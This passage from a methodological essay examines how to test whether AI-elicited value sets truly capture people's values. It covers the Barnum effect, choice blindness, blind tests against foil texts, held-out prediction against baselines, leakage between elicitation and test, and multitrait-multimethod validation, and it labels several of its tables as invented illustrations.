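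Students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of about 4.3. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. They were even less critical of the questionnaire, which only one student rated below 4, and these ratings had no significant relationship to how many statements a student accepted. The most critical student, who accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, still gave the questionnaire a 4.

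The students were not exactly wrong, since most people are critical of themselves at times. In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of the later research, Dickson and Kelly (1985) object to treating such participants as gullible. They argue that people accept these statements because the statements fit and because they have nothing else to compare them with. But it is a mistake to infer from "this is true of me" that the test has revealed something about the individual. In Forer's view, a statement that applies to almost everyone describes a cultural group rather than a person.

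Whether people accept a description also depends on how it is presented. According to Dickson and Kelly, several experiments found that people rate a general sketch as more accurate when told it was written for them than when told it is true of people in general, though two other experiments found no significant difference. In nearly every study, people accept favourable sketches more readily than unfavourable ones.

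AI-generated descriptions benefit in similar ways. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people answer questions about astrology and personality and then play a simulated investment game. Participants received fictitious predictions about their future investing, attributed to an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. A statistical model estimated the perceived validity of the AI predictions at 5.10 out of 7 for its reference group, women with a bachelor's degree who received favourable predictions. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and personality psychology scored about the same as AI.

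Participants rated unfavourable predictions 1.19 points less valid than favourable ones, whatever their supposed source. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis based on the same 238 participants, reports that favourable predictions also seemed more personalised, so flattery can make people feel that a text is specifically about them. Perceived validity also rose with positive attitudes to AI, by 0.04 points for each point on a scale from 4 to 40, or about 1.4 points across the whole scale. Participants who like AI may therefore endorse an AI-written value set partly for that reason. Selecting reflective participants may not help, because Lee and colleagues found no significant link between a more analytic thinking style and perceived validity. The experiment included no genuine predictions, so it can't show how much better an accurate description would have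 scored.

Values cards are easy to agree with for three reasons. The chatbot presents the card as an attempt to capture what the participant has shared, which strongly signals that it was written for them. The card is also favourable by definition, since it lists things the person attends to as part of living well. Finally, the cards tend to be broad. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier account of the same study, says that the researchers usually find "a relatable, more universal value that many would agree with". This breadth makes consensus easier to reach, but it also makes the cards more like Forer's sketch.

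The analogy is imperfect, because a chatbot bases its card on what the participant has just told it, whereas Forer ignored his students' answers. But this means that participants may recognise their own words in the card rather than their values. A card that mentions faith and the Bible will look familiar to someone who has been talking about them, even if the chatbot has drawn the wrong conclusion.

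### Defending answers one did not give

People often don't notice when a description contradicts what they have said, as research on choice blindness shows. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's choice and its apparent outcome do not match. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials used sleight of hand to hand over the other one. Participants missed most of these swaps and explained why they preferred a face they had turned down.

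*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) applied the trick to moral opinions, which are closer to the contents of a value set. In the study, 160 people rated their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. A hidden mechanism then reversed the wording of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, so that someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When the researchers asked participants to read out and explain their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, and many gave coherent arguments for the position they had just rejected.

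These findings matter for interviews in which a chatbot summarises a person's answers and asks whether the summary is right. A participant may accept a wrong summary and then supply reasons that make the agreement look considered, so asking participants to explain their endorsement is a weak safeguard. Researchers can use the trick as a test by reversing one line of a card for some participants, chosen at random, and counting how many object. They have to restore the line and explain the deception before the session ends, and must keep the altered card out of any value set that an AI system will use. If only a third of participants object to the altered line, a high endorsement rate for unaltered cards is weak evidence that each line is right.

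### Showing the value set among foils

The remedy is a blind test, in which participants rate their own value set alongside foils without knowing which text is theirs. Different foils rule out different explanations for a high rating, as these invented results for one method illustrate.

| Text that participants rate | Endorsement | What the comparison indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Their own value set | 89% | Little, until there is something to compare it with |
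| A value set from another participant | 75% | Whether the method captures how people differ |
| A generic text, which a model wrote without any interview | 84% | Whether the interview adds anything to a safe guess |
| Their own value set with its main values reversed | 20% | Whether participants read the text and judge its content |

If 89% of participants endorse their own value set and 75% endorse a stranger's, most of the 89% would have endorsed a value set from someone else's interview too. The 14-point difference is more informative than the 89%. The result looks weaker still against the generic text, which participants endorse only five points less often than their own value set. The reversed text shows that participants are paying attention, but any method that stays roughly on topic should pass that test.

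The same participants should rate both texts. If 178 of 200 participants endorsed their own value set and 150 endorsed the stranger's, those totals alone would not show how many endorsed both.

| | Endorse the stranger's | Reject the stranger's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endorse their own** | 140 | 38 | 178 |
| **Reject their own** | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| **Total** | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Of the 200 participants, 140 endorsed both texts and 12 rejected both, so their answers don't show whether the method can tell people apart. The evidence comes from the other 48, of whom 38 endorsed only their own text and 10 only the stranger's. The difference is (38 − 10) / 200 = 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7.5 to 20.5. Since 75% endorsed the stranger's text, the largest possible difference was 25 points, and the method achieved a little over half of that. When nearly everyone endorses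 the stranger's text, a yes-or-no question can't detect much difference, and researchers need a finer rating scale or a forced choice.

A small difference could come from shared values as well as from vague value sets. People in one country share many values, so two participants may accept each other's cards because both cards are true of both of them. That would be good news for a shared value set. The test for fine-grained cards, in which strangers judge which of two replies a card favours, can distinguish shared values from vague wording.

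The choice of foils determines how hard the test is. If a participant who talked about the Bible must choose between a card about faith and a card about homework, they can choose by topic alone. Foils should come from people who answered the same question, including some with similar backgrounds. Another Christian's card on abortion would be a demanding foil for the "Religious Adherence" card. If a method reuses cards, researchers must also check that the foil is not the participant's own card under another name.

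The same model should write all the texts, with the same format, length and level of detail. The reversed text must also be as flattering as the original, because people reject unfavourable descriptions for their tone. The opposite of "helps friends without being asked" should be a description many people would be proud of, such as "lets friends solve their own problems", and not "ignores friends in need". Researchers should randomise the order of the texts and tell participants that the texts come from several sources and that one may be based on their own interview.

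Participants will recognise a card they have edited, which makes it hard to test them blind. Researchers can run the blind test first, using the unedited draft, and then reveal which text belongs to the participant and invite changes. The edited version needs its own test after a delay, preferably with foils that other participants have edited, so that all the texts are equally polished.

### Ratings, forced choices and edits

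Ratings can show whether a participant likes every text or none, and how much better they find one than another, which other measures don't capture. However, some people give high ratings out of politeness, and the answers depend on the question. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment by Harris and Greene in which people received a genuine profile from a standard personality test, a generic sketch or a profile with their scores inverted. They rated the generic sketch as more accurate than either of the others, but also as less individual. A researcher who had asked only about accuracy would have concluded that the generic sketch was best. Researchers testing value sets therefore need to ask participants both whether the text is true of them and whether it describes them better than it would describe most people in the study.

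Rating each line separately also helps. Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than judgements of specific statements. All but one of his 39 students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic. The average rating of 4.3 does not show this difference. With a values card, participants could rate each thing to pay attention to, and researchers could see which lines people accept from anyone's card and which they accept only from their own.

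A forced choice keeps politeness from inflating the result, since participants have to pick one text however agreeable they feel. Yun and colleagues used a blind choice between value charts. The score is also easy to interpret because the chance rate is known, at 25% for a choice of four texts. Suppose 55% of participants pick their own. If those who did not recognise it guessed evenly among the four, the share who did recognise it is (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 40%. But a forced choice only shows which text fits better than the others. Someone who finds all four poor still has to choose, and a slight resemblance will be enough for a correct answer.

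In a small study, most participants may pick the profile meant to describe them just by chance. Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi (2024), in *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts*, had 23 pupils aged 11 to 13 choose the paragraph they preferred from each of four pairs. From these choices, GPT-4 wrote a profile of each pupil's learning preferences and a second profile that contradicted it. When the pupils saw both profiles without labels, 14 of the 23 (61%) picked the true one as the better description. Guessing would produce a result at least this far from an even split about 40% of the time (p = 0.405). At least 17 pupils would have had to choose correctly for the result to be significant at the 5% level. The data are compatible with a true rate of roughly 41% to 78%, so they don't show whether the profiles worked. The profiles describe how children like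 to learn, not what they value, but the test would work the same way for value sets.

The order of events may also have influenced the pupils' choices. Just before choosing, one group read science texts that GPT-4 had adapted to their true profile, and the other group read texts adapted to the opposite profile. Pupils in the first group chose their true profile 9 times out of 12, compared with 5 out of 11 in the second. This difference could easily be due to chance, but Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the texts may have affected which profile the pupils recognised. Participants in a study of value sets should therefore do the recognition test before they see any chatbot replies based on their value set.

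A participant who makes the effort to rewrite a line has read it and found something wrong with it. A lack of edits is harder to interpret, because the text may be right or the participant may just want to finish. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since adding five words, such as "but only with fellow Christians", can greatly change what a value means. Judges who do not know whose text they are reading should therefore count changes of meaning.

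Edits, like ratings, need a comparison. Researchers can ask participants to correct both their own draft and a foil (a stranger's draft) until each is true of them. If participants make two substantive changes to their own draft and six to the stranger's, the method has saved them four corrections. Two changes to each would mean the interview was no more useful than giving them the stranger's draft.

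These measures are most useful together. A forced choice shows whether participants can identify their value set, ratings show whether they think it is good, and edits show what is wrong with it. For example, if participants can identify their value set but change half of it, the method has picked up something individual without getting the content right.

### Endorsement as permission

Defenders of endorsement can reply that its real importance is political, and that these tests wrongly treat it as a measurement. People are entitled to accept or reject what others say in their name, just as voters may choose a candidate without proving that their choice reflects their deepest values. On this view, a participant who accepts a card has authorised it, even if they might have accepted another. Klingefjord and colleagues rely on a similar argument when they treat endorsement as evidence that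 the moral graph is legitimate.

The argument is convincing for refusals. If a person understands a value set and rejects it, a developer is not entitled to keep using it on that person's behalf just because it correlates strongly with questionnaires. The researchers may be right that the person is mistaken, and they can say so, but the person decides whether the value set is used.

People's acceptance of their value set carries less authority because it depends on what they thought they were accepting. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has real consequences that some people dislike. Acceptance means even less when the values are vague. A person who approves a card about compassion lets the model decide what compassion requires in each conversation.

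Foil tests therefore matter for permission as well as accuracy, though different results count against each. Someone who accepts both their own card and a stranger's may be willing for an assistant to follow either. That is valid permission, but it doesn't show that the method learned anything about them. If participants accept a reversed card as readily as the original, however, they haven't made a decision about its content, so their agreement can't authorise much.

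Researchers should therefore ask about permission separately and name the use. They can ask, in separate questions, whether the text is accurate, whether an assistant may follow it when talking to the participant, and whether a chatbot may follow it when talking to everyone. The participant with the "Religious Adherence" card had already said no to the last of these.

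## Does the value set predict judgements it was not built from?

People can endorse a value set and still object to what an AI system would do with it, because approving a text is different from deciding a case. Held-out prediction tests whether someone who knew only the value set could have anticipated the participant's judgements that weren't used to build it. Vague wording inflates endorsement but doesn't improve prediction. A card about caring for others fits almost everyone, so it doesn't help anyone guess whether a particular participant thinks a nurse should report a friend's mistake.

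### From interview to prediction

The procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers run the elicitation method and obtain the participant's value set.
2. They freeze the value set, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the test answers.
3. The participant judges new cases without access to the value set or the interview.
4. A predictor, usually a language model, reads the value set and nothing else about the participant, and answers the same cases.
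5. The researchers compare the two sets of answers, then repeat step 4 with simpler sources of information in place of the value set.

The predictor must be the same model with the same instructions throughout, since a more capable model would raise the score even if the value set were no better. Its answers can also vary between runs, though this may matter little. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) simulated people's attitudes to retirement and asked 30 simulated people the same question 15 times each. The answers were so consistent that using the majority answer from several runs would not have materially changed the results.

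A prediction can also fail because the case has little to do with the value. Researchers can check for this by telling people the value and asking them to choose an option in each case. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), people learned a user's task and which of two values the user preferred, and they picked the option that expressed that value in 91% of 200 trials. If they had done no better than chance, the cases would have been useless for testing a value set.

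The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the predictor gives the participant's answer. Accuracy treats a confident error and a near miss alike, so some researchers ask the predictor for probabilities. One possible score is then p(correct), the probability the predictor assigned to the participant's answer. If it gives "yes" an 80% chance, p(correct) is 0.8 when the participant says yes and 0.2 when the participant says no. But p(correct) rewards exaggeration. If a predictor correctly believes that "yes" has a 70% chance, its expected score is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 if it reports 70%, but 0.70 if it reports 100%. Logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of p(correct), removes this incentive because its expected value is lowest when the predictor reports the probability it believes.

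The other two measures apply when participants rank several chatbot replies and researchers use the value set to score the same replies. The pairwise win rate is how often a rater prefers the higher-scoring reply in a pair. Rank concordance is the share of pairs that the scores and the combined ranking of all raters put in the same order. Guessing yields 50% on either measure.

### Predicting one person from a conversation

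*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested generative active task elicitation (GATE), a family of methods in which a language model questions the user. GPT-4 interviewed participants for five minutes in one of three ways: it invented cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions. The subject was which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings look like valid email addresses. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences without help. For articles only, two further groups labelled examples from an existing collection. The 388 participants were split across 14 combinations of method and subject, with about 20 to 30 in each.

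Participants then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 read the transcript and assigned a probability to each answer. For each minute of the conversation, the researchers measured how far p(correct), the probability given to the participant's own answer, had risen above its level before any interaction. They then calculated the area under the resulting curve, which favours methods that learn quickly. For example, if one method gains 0.10 steadily over the first minute and then stays level, its area over five minutes is 0.45. A method that climbs steadily to the same 0.10 over all five minutes has an area of 0.25.

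All three kinds of questioning improved significantly on no elicitation for articles and for the moral domain, which concerned stealing bread. For email addresses, only the invented cases did. Yes-or-no questions also beat the unaided paragraph in every domain, but the moral domain had just 121 participants across four methods, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the statistical power to establish a difference there. Five minutes of questions therefore gave GPT-4 some information about a person's views on stealing bread, but it remains unclear whether they gave it more than the person could have written in the same time.

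In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked whether it helps to make people reflect. In their first study, 21 participants decided whether a computer-controlled farmer behaved respectfully while picking apples in a small grid where its neighbours owned orchards. Each participant commented on a few examples. GPT-3.5 then guessed which features the participant was relying on, suggested others and asked whether they mattered. Finally, the participant judged the example the model was least certain about. The resulting "verbal reward model" was GPT-3.5, given the whole conversation and used to classify new behaviour as respectful or not. A non-reflective comparison version used examples chosen in the same way and participants' explanations, but no exchange about features.

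Each participant labelled 50 scenarios after the dialogue, and the researchers tested both versions on 20 that had not been used as examples. Because one label was more common than the other, they used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on respectful and on disrespectful cases. Always giving the more common answer would score 50% on this measure. The reflective version scored 68% and the non-reflective one 59%, a gain of 9 points with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13. In a second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The reflective version scored 65% and the non-reflective one 53%, a gain of 12 points with a wider interval of 4 to 27.

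In the second study, the reflective model also beat one baseline but lost to another. A small neural network trained on the pooled labels of all nine participants scored 77%, 12 points above the reflective model. The comparison was uneven because the network had 30 labels from each person, while the reflective model had six examples. Still, pooling these nine people's answers predicted their judgements better than interviewing them did. In the apple study, a pooled network scored 48%, no better than chance, because participants disagreed more about what respect requires. Personal elicitation is most useful where people differ and labels are scarce.

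### Predicting a crowd from its rubrics

Some methods try to capture what a group wants, so the natural target is the group's ranking. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each up to 20 requests to a chatbot. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants ranked four replies to each request. They then rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own criteria.

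The criteria for a request make up its rubric, which has two versions. The full version contains 15.4 criteria on average, some of which contradict each other. The core version keeps at most four popular, compatible criteria. For the manager's request, the core criteria are that the reply should warn about the legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and not encourage job adverts aimed only at men. A reply's core score is the share of core criteria it meets. The full score gives more weight to criteria with higher average ratings and more raters.

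Participants had already seen the four replies when they wrote their criteria, so a test on the original rankings would have been circular. The researchers therefore ran a separate study on 140 of the requests, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. For each request, everyone ranked the favourite reply from the first study against two rewrites of it by a language model. One rewrite incorporated up to three criteria from the rubric. The other went through the same number of revisions, but only for general helpfulness and clarity.

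Raters preferred the reply with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. This held for both rubrics and for new and returning participants, so the criteria reflect more than the tastes of the people who wrote them. Concordance with the crowd's ranking was 0.75 for the full rubric and 0.76 for the core one. When two replies had similar scores, the rubric predicted preferences only slightly better than chance.

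A win rate just above 60% sounds poor, but it depends on how much the raters agree with one another. Hitzig and colleagues plot this agreement beside the win rates as a reference line. They calculate it as the share of pairs of raters who chose the same winner. An invented example shows how to read such a line. Suppose that in every pair of replies, 70% of raters prefer the crowd's favourite, and that the rubric identifies the crowd's favourite in 75% of pairs. Then:

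- the concordance is 0.75;
- the win rate is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60%;
- two randomly chosen raters agree 0.70² + 0.30² = 58% of the time;
- a perfect shared rubric would have a win rate of 70%.

In this example, the rubric agrees with a typical rater slightly more often than another rater would, but it is ten points below the ceiling. Agreement between raters is lower than the ceiling, as is a person's retest agreement.

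The rewritten replies make the result harder to interpret. A reply that a model has revised to meet a criterion will almost automatically score higher on the rubric. If people prefer it, that is evidence that they like what the rubric asks for. But added warnings and examples may also make the reply longer and more specific, and people may prefer it for those reasons. The general rewrite is a good control for this, but the published win rate combines all three pairs of replies. If raters preferred any rewrite to the original, and any rewrite also met more criteria, the higher-scoring reply would win two of the three comparisons even if the rubric captured nothing about values. The most informative figure would be the win rate of the rubric-based rewrite against the general one, with replies of equal length.

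On the original replies, concordance was only 0.61 for the full rubric and 0.58 for the core one, even though the participants had written their criteria with those replies in front of them. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two studies are hard to compare, because the first used four replies with a wider range of scores. But a wider range should have made the order easier to predict. Part of the difference may be noise, since about 17 people rated each request in the first study and up to 140 could have in the second, and more raters make the crowd's ranking more reliable. Rewriting may also have produced replies that are unusually easy to rank. Testing the rubrics with as many raters as in the second study, on replies that various chatbots wrote without seeing the rubrics, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

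### What is lost when a conversation becomes a value set

In both GATE and the reflective dialogues, the predictor read the whole conversation. The results therefore apply to the questioning, not to any value set a method might extract from the answers. Condensing the answers into a value set loses information, and *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure how much.

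The study used existing datasets of people's ratings, such as whether a chatbot's reply was toxic. A language model used some of a person's ratings to write a value profile, a short description of values that might explain them. A second model, trained on other people's ratings, used the profile to predict the person's remaining ratings. The information in a profile is how much it reduces logarithmic loss compared with predicting without any information about the person. Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the person's raw example ratings and 0.86 with the profile. The examples reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.14, so the profile keeps 70% of the information in the examples.

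The best profiles kept over 70% of the information in the examples on each of the four large datasets, though the examples may have contained only a modest amount. In one dataset, the "raters" were abstract values, rights and duties, not people. Sorensen and colleagues did not interview anyone for the profiles or ask anyone whether they were accurate, and they leave that to future work. They did check whether the predictions followed from what the profiles meant. Given two profiles and two sets of predicted answers, another language model matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset.

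The profiles may also have been less individual than they looked. For political opinions and toxicity, assigning each person to one of eight stock profiles predicted about as well as using a profile written for that person. A method said to capture individual values should therefore have to predict better than a handful of stock profiles.

Interviews also seem to remain predictive when summarised. Park and colleagues had a language model turn their interviews into bullet points, which lowered accuracy on the General Social Survey by only 0.7 percentage points. Randomly deleting 80% of each transcript lowered it by 2.3 points. But the bullet points kept facts about people's lives, many of which a statement of values would leave out, so using a value set might lower accuracy considerably more.

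*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) applies a similar comparison to moral choices. A language model interviews participants, who then answer 25 dilemma questions, and a predictor receives the full transcript, part of it or a summary. According to the subtitle, interviews elicit "traits, not decision policies". For instance, knowing that someone is considerate is not enough to predict which friend they would let down when two need help. The researchers also examine the transcripts and the predictor's reasoning to find where the necessary information was lost. This step is worth copying because it shows whether better interview questions would help. They would if the interviewer never asked about something, but not if the predictor overlooked an answer that was in the transcript.

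### What 84% accuracy is worth

Suppose a value set predicts 84% of participants' held-out judgements, while always predicting the majority's answer to each case is right 80% of the time. The value set improves on that baseline by only four percentage points. If inconsistency in people's own answers limits even a perfect predictor to 90%, the largest possible improvement is ten points, and four points is 40% of that.

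It also helps to see where the four points come from. These invented figures break down 200 judgements:

| | Participant agrees with the majority | Participant departs from the majority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictor gives the majority answer** | 150 | 22 | 172 |
| **Predictor gives the other answer** | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The predictor is right 150 + 18 = 168 times, or 84%. It detects 18 of the 40 judgements in which participants went against the majority, and wrongly attributes an unusual view to them in 10 other cases. Always giving the majority answer would detect none. For an assistant meant to serve people with unusual values, both the 18 correct detections and the 10 false ones matter more than the overall accuracy suggests.

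The majority answer is only one of several baselines, and each rules out a different explanation for a good score.

| Source of predictions | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| The model with no information about the person | Whether the value set adds anything to the model's general knowledge of people |
| The majority answer to the same case | Whether the method detects how this person differs from others |
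| The person's demographics | Whether it goes beyond what age, sex or party would suggest |
| A paragraph the person writes unaided | Whether the questioning was worth the trouble |
| The raw transcript | How much information the value set has lost |
| Another participant's value set | Whether it matters whose values the predictor reads |

The majority baseline requires other people to have judged the same case, but an assistant will constantly meet situations that nobody has judged. The model with no information is the fairer comparison for those situations. Studies should report both, because the majority answer is still the stricter test of whether a method has learned anything specific to the individual. Researchers should also leave out the answer they are predicting when they calculate the majority. Otherwise, in a small sample, the baseline will partly contain that answer.

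The two baselines can differ, so reporting only one is incomplete. Li and colleagues measured gains over the model with no information. They also report that answers to their test questions had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, where 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 means an even split. If every question were equally divisive, a predictor that always gave the majority answer would be right about 77% of the time. Participants differed enough for elicitation to be useful, but a predictor could also have done well without it.

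Demographics improved predictions only slightly in the study by Park and colleagues. Simulations given participants' demographics matched 60.4% of their survey answers, about one point more than always giving the most common answer. Random guessing matched 35%. Sorensen and colleagues likewise found that demographics generally added little, except on a political opinion survey, where party affiliation was highly informative. Their predictions were usually best when they combined demographics with a value profile. To test whether a value set does more than indirectly reveal someone's background, researchers can give the predictor demographics in both conditions and add the value set in only one.

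A paragraph that participants write themselves is often a weak baseline, partly because of how researchers set it up. In the study by Park and colleagues, predictions based on these paragraphs were 59.7% accurate, no better than always guessing the most common answer, but participants had only briefly described their background and personality, not their views on the survey's topics. Li and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving people up to five minutes to write about the test's exact subject. Even so, the paragraphs about email addresses made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". People also overestimated how much they had covered. In the moral domain, their average rating of how well their paragraph covered their views fell from 5.4 to 4.8 out of 7 after they saw the test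 cases.

Researchers can also test whether predictions are specific to the participant by comparing them with the predictions the model makes when it has no information about that person. Park and colleagues found that simulations built from demographics agreed with a no-information simulation 75% of the time, but with the participant only 61% of the time. Simulations built from both interviews and surveys agreed less often with the no-information simulation (64%) and more often with the participant (73%).

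### Leakage between elicitation and test

Leakage occurs when the predictor can find a test answer in the elicitation material without knowing anything about the person's values. One GATE participant told the interviewer that stealing bread to feed a starving child is ethical. If a test case had described a father who takes a loaf for his hungry son, the predictor could have answered correctly just by finding that statement.

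Removing duplicate questions is the obvious precaution. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* deleted survey questions from the simulated people's profiles if they were close in meaning to the test questions. Park and colleagues also removed test questions that overlapped with their interview. They estimate that the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions were still stated in the interviews, and that about four in ten could be inferred from them. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences are legitimate if the aim is to simulate a person, but they provide little evidence about values. A study of value sets should report accuracy separately for cases whose answer someone could look up or infer from facts.

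Leakage can also occur through participants, whose earlier answers may influence their test judgements. In the GATE experiments, people could look back at their conversation while they judged the test cases. The researchers told them not to follow the transcript where it clashed with their intuition, but could not check whether they complied. If participants consult the transcript to stay consistent, a model given the same transcript will predict their judgements misleadingly well. Hiding the conversation and waiting a few days before the test make this less likely. The people who write the predictor's instructions should not see the test answers, because they can gradually adapt the instructions to fit those answers.

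A value should apply to subjects that never came up during elicitation, which is much of the reason for eliciting values instead of opinions. Test cases therefore need new subjects as well as new wording. All the moral test cases in GATE concerned stealing bread, and the CoVal study used new replies to old requests. Such tests show only that a method has captured a person's opinion on a subject or a crowd's wishes for a request. To test for more than this, *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of chatbots adapted to individual users, included an unfamiliar subject. In that study, 530 people who had rated replies in an earlier study returned to try the chatbots in three of the original domains and a new one, emotional wellbeing.

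To test the "Religious Adherence" card, researchers could ask participants another question about abortion, then one about a friend who is leaving the church, then one about a dispute at work. If predictions beat the baselines only on abortion, the card has recorded only an opinion on abortion. A failure on the work dispute is harder to interpret because the card may not apply there. Independent judges should therefore decide which cases a value set covers before anyone sees the participant's answers.

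### Judgements that people would take back

Some researchers reject prediction as a goal. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, adapt a model's advice to people's scores on Schwartz's values. They want the advice to reflect the user's priorities, and state that they do not aim to predict users' choices or agree with their decisions. People often fail to act on their priorities, so a method that predicts their judgements perfectly will reproduce their mistakes. For example, a participant might believe that only merit should count in hiring but consistently rank applicants with foreign names lower. A value set that recorded this prejudice would predict the rankings better than one that recorded the belief in merit, but the participant would presumably want an assistant to follow the second.

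The objection is a good reason not to treat today's judgements as the final standard, but researchers can instead test whether the value set predicts judgements that participants have had a chance to revise. They can give participants time, point out cases they have decided inconsistently, present the best arguments on each side and let them change their answers. Sorensen and colleagues make a related suggestion when they compare value profiles to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. In their comparison, the ratings are the judgements and the profile contains the principles, which the person can edit.

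The answers that participants reverse are the most revealing. For a yes-or-no case, a frozen value set will have predicted either the first answer or the revised one. If people are merely wavering, they are as likely to switch in one direction as in the other, and the value set should match the revised answer about half of the time. Suppose participants reverse 60 judgements after reflection and the value set had predicted the revised answer in 39 of them. It would then have predicted how reflection changed people's answers, which a method that copied their mistakes could not do. A second group should judge the cases twice without the prompts to reflect, to show how many answers change anyway.

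This test works only if participants reflect independently of the value set. If they reread their own values card before revising their answers, they may bring the answers into line with it, which would make the card seem more predictive than it is. Blair and colleagues' participants reflected before labelling the scenarios, but the reflective model later used the same dialogue to predict their labels. Some of the model's advantage over the non-reflective version may therefore come from features the dialogue suggested to participants. A stricter design would elicit values in one session and prompt reflection in another, with different examples and an interviewer who has not seen the value set.

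## Does it match questionnaires and conduct?

Held-out judgements usually come from the same study and the same kind of question as the value set. If a value set captures something lasting about a person, it should also agree with other evidence, such as an established questionnaire, the person's choices when something is at stake, or what their friends have noticed.

Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same attribute. Discriminant validity is the lack of agreement between measures of different attributes. A method that scores how much people value tradition should rank them roughly as a tradition questionnaire does. It should not produce the same ranking as an ambition questionnaire or a count of the words they typed.

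### A table of values and methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed testing convergent and discriminant validity together by measuring several attributes with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. For example, an interview method, a questionnaire and a friend could each score the same people on how much they value tradition and caring for others.

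| | Interview: tradition | Interview: caring | Questionnaire: tradition | Questionnaire: caring | Friend: tradition | Friend: caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview: tradition | (0.75) | | | | | |
| Interview: caring | 0.45 | (0.72) | | | | |
| Questionnaire: tradition | **0.55** | 0.30 | (0.80) | | | |
| Questionnaire: caring | 0.28 | **0.50** | 0.40 | (0.78) | | |
| Friend: tradition | **0.35** | 0.10 | **0.38** | 0.12 | (0.70) | |
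| Friend: caring | 0.08 | **0.30** | 0.10 | **0.32** | 0.35 | (0.70) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold numbers are correlations between two methods' measurements of the same value. Campbell and Fiske apply four checks. First, the bold correlations should be well above zero. Second, they should exceed the correlations between different values measured by different methods, as 0.55 exceeds 0.28 and 0.30. Third, they should exceed the correlations between different values measured by the same method. The interview does less well on this check, because its tradition scores correlate at 0.45 with its own caring scores but at only 0.35 with friends' ratings of tradition. Campbell and Fiske thought that most psychological measures would fail this third check. Fourth, the values should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them, but this check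 is informative only with three or more values.

The table also shows how a shared method inflates agreement. The interview and the questionnaire both rely on self-report, so people who like to present themselves well will seem both traditional and caring on each. Replacing the questionnaire with a friend's report lowers the correlation between the two methods' tradition scores from 0.55 to 0.35, and the correlation between the interview's caring score and the other method's tradition score from 0.30 to 0.10. If friends were only less accurate, both correlations would shrink in proportion, and the second would fall only to about 0.19. About 0.20 of the original 0.55 therefore seems to come from shared self-report. The gap between the two correlations stays at 0.25, which is the better evidence that the interview distinguishes tradition from caring.

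In interviews with 57 people, attitudes to their father and their boss correlated at 0.64, which seems to support the idea of a general attitude to authority. On a checklist of traits, the correlation was only 0.23. Worse, the interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10.

A language model can also be a shared method. If researchers use the same model to write the value sets and to code the diaries they check those sets against, its tendencies will affect both.

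Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, object that raw correlations mix real relations with measurement error, and that the original checks include no significance tests. They use several items for each measure to estimate the correlations between error-free scores, then test the differences statistically. Their demonstration uses data from 18,047 students. Studies of value sets will often be too small for this method and will have to use the simpler table.

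### The questionnaire as a yardstick

The three tradition items in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire describe someone who finds it important to maintain traditional ways of thinking, to follow the customs of their family or a religion, and to honour their culture's practices. A person's score is the mean of the three ratings minus their mean rating over all 57 items. This removes differences in how high people rate items overall. Someone who averages 5 on tradition and 4.6 overall scores +0.4, while someone who averages 4 on tradition and 3 overall scores +1.0 because tradition stands out more among their values.

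Because the adjusted scores average zero for everyone, they show a person's priorities but not how strongly the person holds them. Only one of the questionnaire's tradition items mentions religion, and none covers who should follow a custom, so the questionnaire could neither confirm nor refute the restriction "only with fellow Christians".

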